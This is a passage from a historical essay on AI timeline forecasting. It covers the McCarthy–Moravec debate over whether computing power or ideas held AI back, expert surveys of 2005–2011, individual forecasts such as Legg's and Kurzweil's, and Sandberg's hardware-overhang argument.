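This reply meets part of the criticism. An upper limit needs only one method that would work given enough compute, even if nobody ends up using it, but people must know how to carry that method out. Repeating evolution, for example, would require 10^41 FLOP and a suitable simulated environment, which nobody has designed. The limit from the neural network anchors holds only if larger networks of a familiar kind keep improving until they are good enough. Cotra's argument therefore can't show that computing power was the only thing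 missing, because it assumes that the ideas needed to use that power already exist or will arrive in time. In 2022 she moved her own median date from about 2050 to about 2040.

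## The case that ideas were missing

McCarthy, who headed Moravec's laboratory, thought AI mainly lacked ideas, while Moravec blamed slow machines for the field's disappointing progress. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, McCarthy (1976) saw no guarantee that the ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence or vision "with even a billion times the present processing power", a thousand times more than Moravec had asked for. He also thought that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if people programmed them well enough.

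McCarthy could have been right to doubt current ideas but wrong to be confident in existing computers, because a human-level program might have needed both a new method and a much faster machine. In his comments, he gives reasons for his doubt but hardly any for his confidence.

### McCarthy's comments on Moravec's essay

Moravec wrote that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems and lacked only the machines to run them. McCarthy shared Moravec's general optimism but called this claim "simply false". A brute-force solution needs a complete set of possibilities to try and a test that recognises the right one. Chess has both, because the rules define every legal move and every checkmate. In 1976 nobody could supply either one for understanding a story, so even an infinitely fast computer would have had no program to run.

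McCarthy then used Moravec's own figures to propose an experiment. A slow computer can run any program that a fast one can, given enough time and memory. Moravec's figures gave a PDP-10 160 seconds for each of the visual system's roughly 1,000 operations, so it should fully process one picture in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days. A newer model, the KL-10, would need about nine hours. McCarthy pointed out that Moravec had already used several times 160,000 seconds of computer time. If Moravec really knew a brute-force solution to vision, he could run it overnight and show people the result.

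This is a good reply to anyone who claims to have a finished method, but a weaker one to someone who hopes to find the method by experiment, as Moravec did. Testing 100 versions of a program on 100 pictures each, at 160,000 seconds a picture, would take about 50 years. Learning from moving images would be even slower. At ten images a second, a PDP-10 would need about 18 days to process one second of video and more than 180 years to process an hour. Moravec also warned that the machine might not have room to store a picture of that size.

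McCarthy's comments on evolution were less effective. He objected that animals' use of nerve cells doesn't show that machines should use something similar, because engineers can produce designs that evolution can't reach. But he added that he might have misunderstood Moravec, who might only have been comparing nerve cells with hormones. The essay does make that comparison, so the objection largely doesn't apply. McCarthy also remarked that evolution had apparently spent most of its two billion years on very simple organisms. If anything, this supports Moravec, because it leaves less time for the steps from simple animals to people, which suggests they were not especially hard.

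Moravec (1978), in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, later used a similar argument to forecast progress. Evolution took about 300 million years to get from the first neuron to the worm, about as long again to reach simple vertebrates, and about as long again to reach people. Engineers had developed electronic switches by 1920 and computers by 1950, and Moravec expected semi-intelligent machines by 1980, so he forecast truly smart machines by 2010. The analogy doesn't explain why the next step in engineering should take as long as the last one.

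McCarthy conceded that "the shortest path to artificial intelligence" might well include Moravec's million-fold increase in computing power. This is compatible with his view that existing computers were fast enough. Even if an efficient program is possible, researchers may find an inefficient one sooner and learn from it how to write the efficient one. If so, faster machines would have brought human-level AI nearer even though the final program didn't need them.

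Moravec revised his essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* in July 1976 and again by 1978. He first wrote that modern man was "probably not" the most intelligent animal. McCarthy disagreed, and Moravec changed this to "perhaps not". He kept the sentence about brute-force solutions word for word.

### The same view from 1961 to 2007

Fifteen years earlier, Claude Shannon had considered missing ideas a bigger obstacle than hardware. In remarks from a 1961 panel discussion that Muehlhauser reprints, Shannon accepted that a computer could in principle imitate a brain, but he saw two practical difficulties, which Dreyfus also raised later. Computers were too slow, and people did not know how the brain works. Shannon thought this ignorance was "even more important".

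Shannon suggested a new type of computer for pattern recognition and translation, in which groups of components would share each function and no single transistor would have a simple job. He expected it to be very hard to invent. But if someone solved the theoretical problem within a few years, he thought the hardware would probably be ready, because engineers were shrinking components so quickly. McCarthy (2007), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, was sceptical about new kinds of machine. He observed that their inventors usually simulated them on an ordinary computer, then came to doubt that they were worth building.

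At the same panel, Minsky argued that an IBM 704 with more memory might match people in fairly broad areas. His reason, according to Muehlhauser's extracts, was that the 704 was solving problems an order of magnitude harder than it had in 1958 or 1959. The gain came from better programs, since the computer was the same model. Minsky also bet that a properly programmed 704 could read printed letters faster than a person, and eventually handwriting too. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, asked how long he would have to wait and complained that people liked to talk about future events that nobody could disprove.

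In 1977, McCarthy asked for 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project, saying that the field needed "conceptual breakthroughs" and that success would take five to 500 years. He had given the same range since at least 1972, when he explained that one stroke of genius might be enough or that many successive discoveries might be necessary. Almost nothing could contradict so wide a forecast, but the width follows from his view that ideas were missing. He had no trend from which to predict when new ideas would arrive, as Moravec had with the falling price of computing.

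By 1984 expert systems had become fashionable, but Minsky and Roger Schank, an AI researcher known for his work on language, were unimpressed. According to a *Fortune* article that Muehlhauser quotes, they thought these systems mostly used 20-year-old programming techniques that had become practical only because computing power was cheaper. They expected significant advances to come from breakthroughs in programming.

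Their complaint gives Moravec's argument considerable support. If techniques from the 1960s began saving companies millions of dollars once computers were cheap enough, expensive hardware had delayed some useful programs by many years. But Minsky and Schank were interested in intelligence rather than savings, and expert systems never became generally intelligent.

McCarthy (2004) asked in a talk whether human-level AI would come from "more of the same", such as computers a thousand times faster, more rules for Cyc, or bigger neural networks. He answered "No" and said fundamental new ideas were most likely necessary. His answer about neural networks was the riskiest, because other researchers could test it by building bigger ones.

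In 2007 McCarthy wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough, "if only we knew how to program them". Those computers included the PDP-10s he and Moravec had argued about, so he had not changed his mind. He acknowledged that some people thought AI needed much faster computers as well as new ideas.

### The ideas McCarthy thought were missing

In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, which he drafted in the late 1990s and published in 2007, McCarthy described what programs still lacked. He thought Newell and Simon had been too optimistic because they took problem solving to mean turning one expression into another by permitted steps, but someone first has to decide which expressions and steps are relevant.

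McCarthy called a problem "bounded" if a person has decided in advance which facts are relevant. An astronomer predicting a comet's path may include gravity and leave out the gas that escapes from the comet. If the prediction turns out badly, the astronomer has to add the gas, because the theory includes no way to add it. McCarthy thought that nearly all AI programs dealt only with bounded problems. People usually face what he called the common-sense informatic situation, in which nobody has fixed the relevant facts beforehand.

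His main example was an exam question that asks how to find the height of a building with a barometer. The expected answer is to compare the air pressure at the top and bottom. But a student could also:

- drop the barometer from the roof and time its fall;
- compare the length of its shadow with that of the building's;
- lower it to the ground on a string and measure the string;
- offer it to the janitor in exchange for the height.

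A teacher can judge all these answers without having thought of them beforehand, but a programmer who wanted a computer to mark the exam could not list every fact about shadows, string and janitors that a student might use.

This is close to Dreyfus's argument about betting on a horse race, but McCarthy did not conclude that the problem was beyond digital computers. He wanted better ways to represent facts and reason about them. In *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy (1975) expected people to eventually build machines that could do any intellectual task humans can.

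One thing programs needed was a way to jump to sensible conclusions and withdraw them later. In ordinary logic, a new fact never cancels an earlier conclusion. But a person who hears that Tweety is a bird assumes that Tweety flies, then drops the assumption on learning that Tweety is a penguin. McCarthy's method for this, circumscription, assumes that as few things are abnormal as the known facts allow. McCarthy illustrated it with rules like these:

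1. Things don't fly unless they are abnormal in respect A. Birds are abnormal in respect A.
2. Birds fly unless they are abnormal in respect B. Penguins are abnormal in respect B.
3. Penguins don't fly unless they are abnormal in respect C.

No rule makes anything abnormal in respect C, so the program assumes that nothing is. It also assumes that only birds are abnormal in respect A and only penguins in respect B. Under these assumptions, all birds except penguins fly, and nothing else does. McCarthy had hoped that a simple version of this method would also handle the effects of actions, but he reported that it "didn't work out when I tried it".

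Programs also had to reason with approximate concepts. Nobody can say exactly which rocks belong to Mount Everest, yet Hillary and Tenzing definitely climbed it in 1953. Similarly, feeding a chicken helps it and wringing its neck harms it, though there may be no fact about whether it would be better off living in comfort until slaughter or living free among foxes. McCarthy thought trying to define such concepts precisely was a waste of time. He wanted programs to draw firm conclusions from them anyway, as people do.

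McCarthy also wanted programs to reason about context. The name "Holmes" refers to a judge in American legal history and a poet in American literary history. He wrote logical statements in which each fact held only within its own context, and added a statement outside both contexts that the poet was the judge's father. A program that could not reason outside a context would have to treat the two descriptions as a contradiction.

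McCarthy used the term elaboration tolerance for a related ability, taking in a new fact without needing a programmer to start again. In a well-known puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat for two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. McCarthy imagined adding that one missionary is Jesus Christ, who can walk on water, or that there is a one in ten chance that the river is too rough. A person adjusts at once, but a program that describes each position only by counting the people on each bank cannot represent either fact.

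McCarthy thought that people and computers differed most in their heuristics, and that the enormous speed of computers hid this difference in many applications. In 1959 he had proposed the Advice Taker, a program that would accept advice about a subject as statements. By his own account, neither he nor anyone else had managed to start on the heuristic part in almost 40 years. He would have been content with a general program that, once advised, ran at a twentieth of the speed of one written for the subject.

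Faster computers would not have given hand-written programs any of these abilities. But McCarthy's list doesn't show that a program with all of them would have run on a PDP-10. The abstract of one of his lectures, published by the University of Toronto, separates the problem of giving a program enough knowledge from that of finding a path through the "combinatorial maze of possibilities". A program that knew enough to succeed could still have had to search through a great many possibilities.

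The list also reflects McCarthy's preference for writing knowledge down in logic. He admitted that a learning or evolutionary system "might achieve the human-level performance without the understanding". In that case researchers would have needed a good learning method, and possibly far more computing power to use it, instead of having to work out the logic of context and approximate concepts themselves.

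### Moravec's answer

Moravec thought slow machines were distorting research by "creating problems where there are none" and making others impossibly difficult. He said early researchers had widely suspected their computers were too small, but the field had since swept this suspicion "under the rug". He blamed wishful thinking and a fear that funders would decide AI was impractical. This may be true of some people, but it is a weak answer to McCarthy, who openly said success might be 500 years away.

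Moravec's point about experiments was better. He acknowledged that even an adequate computer would need the right program, and that people disagreed about how long it would take to write. But he added that researchers could not run many critical experiments on computers that were too small and slow.

Results in computer chess gave Moravec some support. In 1974 McCarthy had guessed that the next big improvement in chess programs would come from a good way of recognising patterns on the board. Instead, a program from Northwestern University won the Minnesota Open in March 1977, and a later version won a game against the chess master David Levy in August 1978, though Levy won the match. Moravec attributed much of the program's success to its computer, which carried out 14 million instructions a second and was about ten times as fast as earlier chess machines.

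McCarthy did not regard victories in computer chess as progress in understanding intelligence. In 2007 he compared the field to genetics if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies to win races. His complaint is reasonable if chess programs are meant to help discover how people think. But faster computers had enabled the programs to play well, which he had expected to require a new idea.

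Moravec later accepted that McCarthy's view of old computers could seem plausible for reasoning, but he thought it absurd for seeing and hearing, because the raw data alone would overwhelm a small machine.

A program would receive about 10 million points of data a second, by his earlier figures for the eye. A PDP-10 carried out about a million instructions a second, or one for every ten points, so it could not even have read all the data, whatever new ideas about vision it used.

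At Moravec's figure of 100 instructions for each edge detection, a PDP-10 could have handled only about 1,000 points in each image, equivalent to a picture of roughly 32 by 32 points. That limit would have applied even to a clever program that ignored most of the picture, which McCarthy could have proposed in reply. Moravec's argument is therefore convincing for a machine that must see as quickly and in as much detail as a person. It doesn't rule out a machine that takes two days over each picture, or one that reasons well but can't see. McCarthy himself seems to have been less sure about vision, since he wrote "perhaps" about it but not about intelligence in general.

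Moravec also saw a trade-off between the effort of designing a program and the computing power it needs. In his 1976 essay, he noted that a vision program was easier to write in the programming language Lisp than in the machine's own instructions, but could need 10 to 100 times as much computing. He later applied the same reasoning to intelligence as a whole. Simulating every neuron would take an enormous computer but little understanding of how thinking works. A much more abstract program might run on an ordinary computer, but devising it might take geniuses several lifetimes. He added that nobody knew whether existing machines could run even the most efficient program possible.

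A recent case in computer vision fits his complaint that researchers spend too long looking for ways to save computation. A researcher quoted in New Savanna (2026) spent months at Oxford designing clever structures for vision programs. In early 2021 a simple system beat his approach by using far more computing power for pretraining, the initial stage in which a program learns from many examples. He later found the same lesson in Moravec's 1976 essay. This is one person's experience, and the winning system still depended on a learning method that somebody had to invent.

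### Testing the claim about old computers

If McCarthy was right, at least one possible program would have given a computer of the 1970s human-level intelligence. One working example would prove this, but disproving it by trial and error would require ruling out every program the computer could hold. The main memory of a PDP-10 held at most 2^18 words of 36 bits, or about 9.4 million bits, so there were 2 to the power of 9.4 million ways to fill it, a number with about 2.8 million digits.

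Computer scientists can prove that some precisely defined tasks, such as sorting a list by comparing pairs of items, need a minimum amount of work. Nobody has defined human-level intelligence precisely enough for such a proof. McCarthy noted a similar difficulty with program length, since there is no general way to prove that a program is the shortest one that produces a given result.

Memory is easier to argue about than speed. If common sense required only the 100,000 facts that Minsky once suggested, a PDP-10 would have had about 94 bits of memory for each fact, enough for a dozen letters. For the 24.5 million rules that Cyc had in 2017, it would have had less than half a bit each. Disks and tapes could have held more, but the program would then have spent much of its time fetching facts. This is some evidence against the claim that a PDP-10 was large enough, but only if a human-level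 program needs that much written knowledge. Minsky's claim about the IBM 704 avoided this objection because he allowed the machine a larger memory.

The long failure to write a human-level program doesn't show whether computing power or ideas were missing, because McCarthy and Moravec both expected it. McCarthy held that if people outperform computers at a task, or computers need a lot of computation to do as well as people, then the programmers don't understand the mechanisms that would do the task efficiently. By this rule, Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov showed that ideas were missing, just as a defeat would have.

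The rule is useful advice for researchers, who have good reason to look for a more efficient method when the one they have needs a lot of computation. But it is poor evidence about what old computers could do, because it assumes that a more efficient method always exists. Moravec's figures for the eye suggest that sometimes it doesn't, at least for a machine that has to keep up with a person.

Narrower claims are easier to test, because once someone has solved a task on a fast computer, others can count the operations the best program needs and work out how long an older computer would take. McCarthy made such a claim about chess. He said that human players divide a position into parts, analyse each one, and then consider how they interact, and that Deep Blue made up for lacking this mechanism by doing many millions of times as much computation. He expected that a better understanding of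 such mechanisms would lead to human-level chess programs that did far less computation. He also blamed the lack of this understanding for the "scandalous weakness" of programs that played Go.

Suppose researchers spend years experimenting on fast computers and end up with a program that runs well on a PDP-10. That would prove that the PDP-10 had been fast enough to run the program, but people using only PDP-10s might never have discovered it.

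## How far away experts placed human-level AI, 2005 to 2011

By 2008 a good desktop computer was tens of thousands of times faster than the PDP-10s that McCarthy and Moravec had argued about. Programs were doing useful work on problems that symbolic AI had failed to solve, but none of them was generally intelligent. Experts' predictions for when human-level AI would arrive ranged from the 2020s to never, depending a good deal on who was asked. Those who gave reasons blamed missing ideas more often than slow machines.

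### What programs could do around 2008

In DARPA's Urban Challenge in November 2007, driverless vehicles had to cover about 60 miles on the streets of a closed air base in California while obeying traffic rules and avoiding other cars. Six of the eleven finalists finished, and the winner, Carnegie Mellon's Boss, averaged about 14 miles an hour. The teams had a digital map of the roads beforehand, and the course had no pedestrians or traffic lights.

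The leading translation programs used millions of sentences that people had already translated to estimate how likely one phrase was to correspond to another. They no longer relied on hand-written grammar. In a US government evaluation in 2005, Google's Arabic-to-English program scored about 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how many short runs of words also appear in human translations. Peter Norvig of Google pointed out in 2006 that nobody on the research staff spoke Arabic.

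Speech recognition used similar statistical methods. On recorded telephone conversations, the best systems of the mid-2000s got about 15% of the words wrong, roughly three times as many as human transcribers. Object recognition was weaker. In one standard test, programs studied 30 examples of each of 101 kinds of object, then had to identify which kind a photograph showed. A leading program of 2006 got about 65% right, although the object was usually large and near the middle of the picture.

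In February 2011 IBM's Watson played the television quiz *Jeopardy!* against its two most successful human champions. Watson won $77,147 to their $24,000 and $21,600, but it answered "Toronto" in a category about US cities.

None of these abilities carried over to other tasks. Boss's software contained nothing that would help with translation, and Google's program could not have answered a question about the text it had just translated. Researchers could reuse the general approach of learning from examples, but they needed new data and more design work for each new task.

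Still, statistical methods had changed the way many researchers worked, although McCarthy continued to prefer logic. Eugene Charniak, whose story about Jack's kite had illustrated the common-sense knowledge problem, said in 2006 that statistics had taken over language processing because it worked.

### The surveys and the AAAI panel

After the 1972 survey, Muehlhauser knew of no other poll of experts on human-level AI until 2005. Several followed within a few years. They used different definitions and only some collected probability estimates, so their results are not strictly comparable.

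| Survey | Who answered | What they had to date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bainbridge, 2005 | 26 contributors to reports on new technologies | The power and knowledge to build machines functionally equivalent to the brain | Median 2085 |
| AI@50, 2006 | Unknown number at the Dartmouth anniversary conference | Computers simulating every aspect of human intelligence | 41% more than 50 years; 41% never |
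| Klein, 2007 | 888 people online | AI surpassing human-level intelligence | Median between 2030 and 2050 |
| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 people at a conference on general AI | Passing the Turing test | 10% by 2020, 50% by 2040, 90% by 2075 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | 35 people at a conference on machine intelligence | Machines that can replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks | 10% by 2028, 50% by 2050, 90% by 2150 |
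| Kruel, 2011–2012 | 20 interviewees who gave full answers | AI roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming | 10% by 2025, 50% by 2035, 90% by 2070 |

The dates in the last three rows are medians. For example, half of Sandberg and Bostrom's respondents thought human-level AI would more likely than not arrive by 2050.

AI@50 was a conference at Dartmouth College in July 2006, fifty years after the meeting that gave the field its name. When asked "when will computers be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence?", only 18% of respondents chose an answer within 50 years. It is unclear who the respondents were. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) describes them as handpicked academic researchers. But AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* (2014) could not establish how many people answered, and reports Muehlhauser's suspicion that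 many were college students. He also thought that some had taken "every aspect" to include consciousness, which would make "never" a more natural answer.

The veterans of 1956 disagreed as well. McCarthy thought human-level AI was likely but not certain by 2056. Oliver Selfridge did not expect it by then, while Ray Solomonoff thought really smart machines were not far off. In *It's a no-brainer*, a newspaper report on the conference, Bradbury concluded that developers still had far to go.

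The AGI-09 survey took place in Washington in March 2009. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a name some researchers adopted to distinguish their goal from programs for single tasks. Of the 21 respondents, 17 were doing AI research, and 11 were academics, including six PhD students. Goertzel and colleagues asked them about four milestones: passing the Turing test by conversing well enough to be taken for a person, solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, doing Nobel-quality science, and surpassing people altogether. The median dates by which respondents saw a 50% chance of reaching each milestone were 2030 for the third-grade test, 2040 for the Turing test and 2045 for Nobel-quality science.

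The respondents disagreed about which milestone was hardest. Some thought a machine might do Nobel-quality science before it passed the Turing test, because it would have to hide its superior abilities and fake human irrationality to pass for a person. One respondent thought better language processing might enable a machine to pass a third-grade exam "without actually creating an AI as intelligent as a third-grade child".

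The Turing test was ambiguous. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the interviewers told respondents who asked to assume an hour-long conversation, because a chatbot might pass a five-minute one with tricks. Not everyone asked, so the 2040 date probably mixes forecasts of two quite different achievements.

*Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) polled people at a conference in Oxford on 16 January 2011, and about 41% of those present replied. It defined human-level AI more strictly, as a machine that "can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. Respondents were asked to assume that no global catastrophe would halt progress. The middle half of their dates for a 50% chance of human-level AI ran from 2040 to 2080, and the latest was 3050. Two respondents thought human-level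 AI would never happen.

The same questionnaire asked how likely Watson was to win at *Jeopardy!* the following month. The median answer was 64.5%, and nobody went above 90%. One respondent confused a practice match with the real one and thought Watson had already won. A single quiz result is little evidence of how well these people could forecast, but most were not very confident in Watson only a month before it won.

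Alexander Kruel interviewed researchers for the website LessWrong, using a narrower definition than the Oxford poll and getting earlier dates. His question allowed an AI that was better than people at some subjects and worse at others, and it left out social skills. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014) reports that he questioned 37 people, of whom 20 gave all three dates. A wider group of 27 gave answers detailed enough to classify, and of these, 10 worked on general AI and 13 on other kinds.

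Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the main American professional society for AI (the AAAI), convened a panel of leading researchers in 2008 to consider the field's long-term future. The panel met at Asilomar in California in February 2009 and did not publish a date for human-level AI. Most of its members doubted that machines would soon set off an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design better AI systems faster and faster, but they wanted more research on how to predict and check the behaviour of complex programs.

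### Whom the surveys asked

The AGI-09 respondents gave even odds of a machine passing the Turing test by 2040. Less than three years earlier, 82% of the AI@50 respondents had said the milestone they were asked about was more than 50 years away or would never be reached. The two surveys had different respondents and questions, and opinion had not changed as much as their results suggest.

In 2012 and 2013, Bostrom and a co-author put the same questions about human-level AI to several groups. According to AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), the median year by which respondents saw a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2040 at a conference on general AI, 2048 at one on the philosophy and theory of AI, and 2050 among members of the Greek AI association. Since the wording was the same, the difference of about ten years came from the choice of respondents. The surveys of 2005 to 2011 ranged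 much more widely, from 2035 to 2085 even without the people who said "never", so differences in wording probably account for a large part of that range.

Even ten years may understate the effect, because all three groups consisted of people who chose to reply, and people who think human-level AI is a silly topic are less likely to answer a survey about it. The response rate was 65% at the conference on general AI and only 10% in the Greek association.

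AI Impacts gives two reasons to expect researchers who work on general AI to be optimistic. People who think a goal is near are more likely to work on it, and most people underestimate how long their own projects will take. But these researchers also know the most about the subject, so it would be a mistake to ask only outsiders.

The Oxford poll suggests that respondents' choice of conference mattered more to their answers than their profession did. In *When will we get our robot overlords?*, Sandberg, blogging as Anders3 (2011), found no real differences between the philosophers, AI researchers and other academics who answered, though with 35 people he could easily have missed one. But they had all come to hear about machine intelligence. The Future of Humanity Institute programme included Bostrom on controlling superintelligence, Yudkowsky on why "friendly AI" is difficult, and Demis Hassabis,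 a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, on combining neuroscience with machine learning to build AGI. Sandberg wrote that the poll "doesn't prove anything in particular" and that people who answer such surveys seem to share a similar mental model.

Published forecasts had the same problem, because many came from two connected sources. Of the 65 that Muehlhauser examined, 23 came from Kruel's interviews and 18 from a close group of futurists who had met on mailing lists in the 1990s. Kruel had published most of his interviews on a website that one of those futurists, Yudkowsky, co-founded. Agreement among the forecasts is therefore weaker evidence than their number suggests.

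### Individual forecasts and their reasons

Shane Legg, another co-founder of DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028 in a 2011 interview. He later told TIME that he had first made the prediction more than two decades earlier. Legg has explained that he expected computing power and digital data to keep growing exponentially. On this view, that growth would make it increasingly valuable to find algorithms that improved with both, which would lead researchers to the missing ideas.

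At the end of 2011 he described his forecast more exactly, as a log-normal distribution with a mode (its most likely year) of 2025 and a mean of 2028. A log-normal distribution rises quickly to a peak and has a long tail of later dates. If he measured from the end of 2011, the mode is about 13 years away and the mean about 16. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of the waiting time. Then:

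1. The mode is e^(μ − σ²) = 13 and the mean is e^(μ + σ²/2) = 16.
2. Dividing the second by the first gives e^(1.5σ²) = 16/13, so σ² is about 0.14 and σ about 0.37.
3. The median wait is e^μ, or about 15 years, which puts the 50% date near the beginning of 2027.
4. The 90% date is about 24 years away, around 2036.

Legg's forecast therefore left a good deal of room for a later arrival than the single year people usually quote.

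Kurzweil set a fixed date of 2029 for human-level AI, based largely on the hardware trend. J. Storrs Hall, quoted by the Foresight Institute, said Kurzweil assumed that AI would need a neuron-level simulation of the brain, based on the circuit diagrams of real brains. Hall considered this a conservative baseline "with every advance made the hard way". That description is fair for the hardware, but the baseline assumes that scientists would have the circuit diagrams in time. Many in the AI@50 audience disagreed when Kurzweil told them to expect a machine that could pass the Turing test within a quarter of a century.

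Nils Nilsson, who wrote a history of the field, had proposed replacing the Turing test with an employment test, which asks how many of the jobs people do a machine could do. In his interview with Kruel, he rephrased the question in terms of jobs and gave a 10% chance that AI would do about 80% of them at least as well as people by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100. He saw no single moment at which AI would reach the human level, because programs already beat people at chess, calculus and many kinds of scheduling.

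Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, distrusted direct guesses about the future. From around 2012 he informally asked about ten AI experts how far their own subfields had come towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years. According to AI Impacts, about half answered between 5% and 10%. At those rates, covering the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. Only one of the six who commented on acceleration thought progress was speeding up.

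Hanson's method draws on what researchers know about their field's past, which is more than they know about its future. But it also requires them to estimate what fraction of the work is finished, and a researcher who doesn't know what human-level vision will take can't do that. The extrapolation also assumes a steady pace. A large survey in 2016 included similar questions and, at first glance, did not produce such long timelines.

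The sceptics in IEEE Spectrum's June 2008 issue mostly attacked the "singularity", the idea that self-improving machines will soon change life beyond recognition. Gordon Moore, whose observation about the number of transistors on a chip underlay most hardware forecasts, said he didn't expect a singularity, at least for a long time. He thought human development involved more than intellectual ability. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that processing power is "not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems". The science journalist John Horgan argued that neuroscientists still didn't know how the brain encodes information, so nobody could copy it.

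Pinker and Horgan argued well against deriving a date from hardware alone, but their arguments applied less to Legg, who also expected better algorithms. Their essays also aren't forecasts of how long human-level AI would take, because someone can doubt a singularity and still expect human-level AI within decades, as Rodney Brooks of MIT more or less did in the same issue.

### What they thought was missing

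The AGI-09 survey asked what would happen if the field received $100 billion a year. If slow machines had been the obstacle, so much money should have brought success a lot closer. Yet AI Impacts reports that the respondents' dates moved by only a few years. (Because of a typing error, some of them considered $1 billion instead.)

Many experts told Goertzel and colleagues that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated people. Some expected big budgets to slow progress by turning scholars into administrators or by backing one approach too heavily, as they thought Japan's Fifth Generation project had done in the 1980s. These experts stood to gain from more funding, which makes their doubts more believable.

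In hindsight the sum looks more useful than they thought. On paper, one year's money would have bought about a thousand supercomputers like Roadrunner, with a combined speed of 10^18 FLOP/s. Running at full speed for 10^7 seconds, just under four months, they would have performed 10^25 FLOP, about the training compute of GPT-4. But real machines don't run at full speed, and a thousand separate supercomputers would have been hard to connect.

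Nobody in 2009 knew that such a network was worth training, or how to design it. The respondents also didn't agree on which idea was missing. The survey listed neural networks, probability theory, evolutionary learning, hand-written knowledge and several other approaches. Probability theory had the most support, but no approach had strong support from more than a few people. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), the published version of the study, reported that most respondents preferred to combine several approaches.

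Ben Goertzel, who ran the survey with Seth Baum and his father, Ted Goertzel, was more hopeful about a concentrated effort than his respondents were. He thought researchers already had most of the parts and needed to combine them in one design, which he tried to do in the open-source project OpenCog. In talks from 2006, he suggested that a positive singularity could be ten years away "if we really, really try".

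J. Storrs Hall, an independent researcher, blamed both hardware and ideas, and thought the hardware had held back the ideas. In a passage from *Beyond AI* (2007) republished by the Foresight Institute, he argued that slow computers had biased researchers towards algorithms that ran quickly on machines doing one step at a time. He thought researchers had wasted a great deal of effort making programs efficient before they had any that were generally intelligent. He wrote that it would be time to optimise such algorithms "when we have ones that work, which we do not at present".

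Hall's hardware forecast turned out to be too cautious. His best guess was that a human-level machine would need about 3 × 10^13 operations a second, close to Moravec's figures, and he had expected to buy that for $1,000 around 2020. By 2009, graphics cards that did about 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s cost roughly $500. Sixteen of them, for about $8,000, would have reached his figure, and he said he would be happy to try to build an AI on such a machine. If he was right about the hardware, the main thing missing was working algorithms, but the hardware was still too slow if human-level AI needed much more computing power than Moravec estimated, or a great deal of it for training.

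Yudkowsky also thought that understanding of intelligence was scarcer than computing power. In a 2008 essay he argued that outsiders talk about hardware because it is easy to measure, while nobody can plot progress in understanding intelligence on a graph. But he regarded computing power as a partial substitute for understanding. Natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding, through an enormous amount of trial and error, so people with faster computers might succeed while understanding less of what they had built. He thought this made faster computers dangerous, because they would not make it easier to build an AI with good goals.

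### If software comes last

Carl Shulman, a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, and Anders Sandberg asked what would follow if the software pessimists were right. They presented the argument in October 2010 in a talk called "Implications of a Software-limited Singularity". Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, summarised it on his blog the next day. He began with an argument that he attributed, in various forms, to Moravec and others:

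1. Computers as powerful as a human brain will be cheap by, for example, 2040.
2. Within 30 years of that, researchers will have used them to build human-level AI.
3. That AI will set off an intelligence explosion.
4. The explosion will therefore happen by 2070.

Sandberg thought the first step was quite plausible and the third moderately plausible. Critics usually attacked the second, because people can have good hardware without knowing how to write the program. Sandberg found that faster machines had clearly helped with chess, text processing and computer vision, but that better software often produced larger jumps. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically.

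He suspected that progress depended on rare insights that had to come one after another. Ten thousand people working for a year probably can't match a thousand working for ten years, because each experiment has to finish before anyone can use its results. If he was right, progress would be slow and irregular whatever happened to hardware.

The comparison with a billionfold growth is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nobody has a scale on which intelligence could grow a billionfold. The combinatorial explosion also means that better hardware should bring only small gains in search problems, even if hardware is the only thing that improves.

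The main argument doesn't depend on that comparison. Suppose a human-level program needs 10^15 FLOP/s to run, and the computing power a project can afford grows tenfold every five years. If the software is ready as soon as the project can afford 10^15 FLOP/s, the project can run one copy and needs more computers to run others. If the software takes another 20 years, the project can afford 10^19 FLOP/s and can immediately run 10,000 copies. If the program could instead use all that power to think faster, it would do a year's thinking in less than an hour.

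Sandberg called this spare capacity a "hardware overhang". People who think software is easy should therefore expect human-level AI early, followed by changes about as gradual as the growth of computing power, while those who think software is hard should expect it late, followed by a very sudden change. He thought it difficult to argue coherently for a late but smooth transition, and he considered a sudden one more dangerous because societies would have little time to prepare or make the machines safe.

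This conclusion could be wrong in at least two ways. First, a late transition might be fairly smooth if the first working program is so inefficient that it uses up the hardware that accumulated while people were looking for it. Second, an early transition might be sudden. The blog post compares the available hardware with what a program needs to run, but a system that learns needs far more for training. A computer that performs 10^25 FLOP of training in four months does about 10^18 FLOP/s. After training, the same computer could run about 1,000 copies of a program that needs 10^15 FLOP/s. Training this kind of AI therefore leaves a hardware overhang even if the software arrives no later than the hardware.

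The argument also treats software and hardware as separate, but faster machines may help researchers develop the software sooner, as Moravec and Legg expected. That would limit how large an overhang could grow. Sandberg acknowledged that faster hardware had helped researchers search for new algorithms and use larger datasets, but he thought the effect was weak.

Sandberg mentioned brain emulation as a possible way to avoid a late and sudden transition, since he expected it to depend more on hardware than on new ideas. He admitted that neuroscience might be the bottleneck, in which case sufficient computing power would again arrive before the knowledge needed to use it.

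### The forecasts in October 2026

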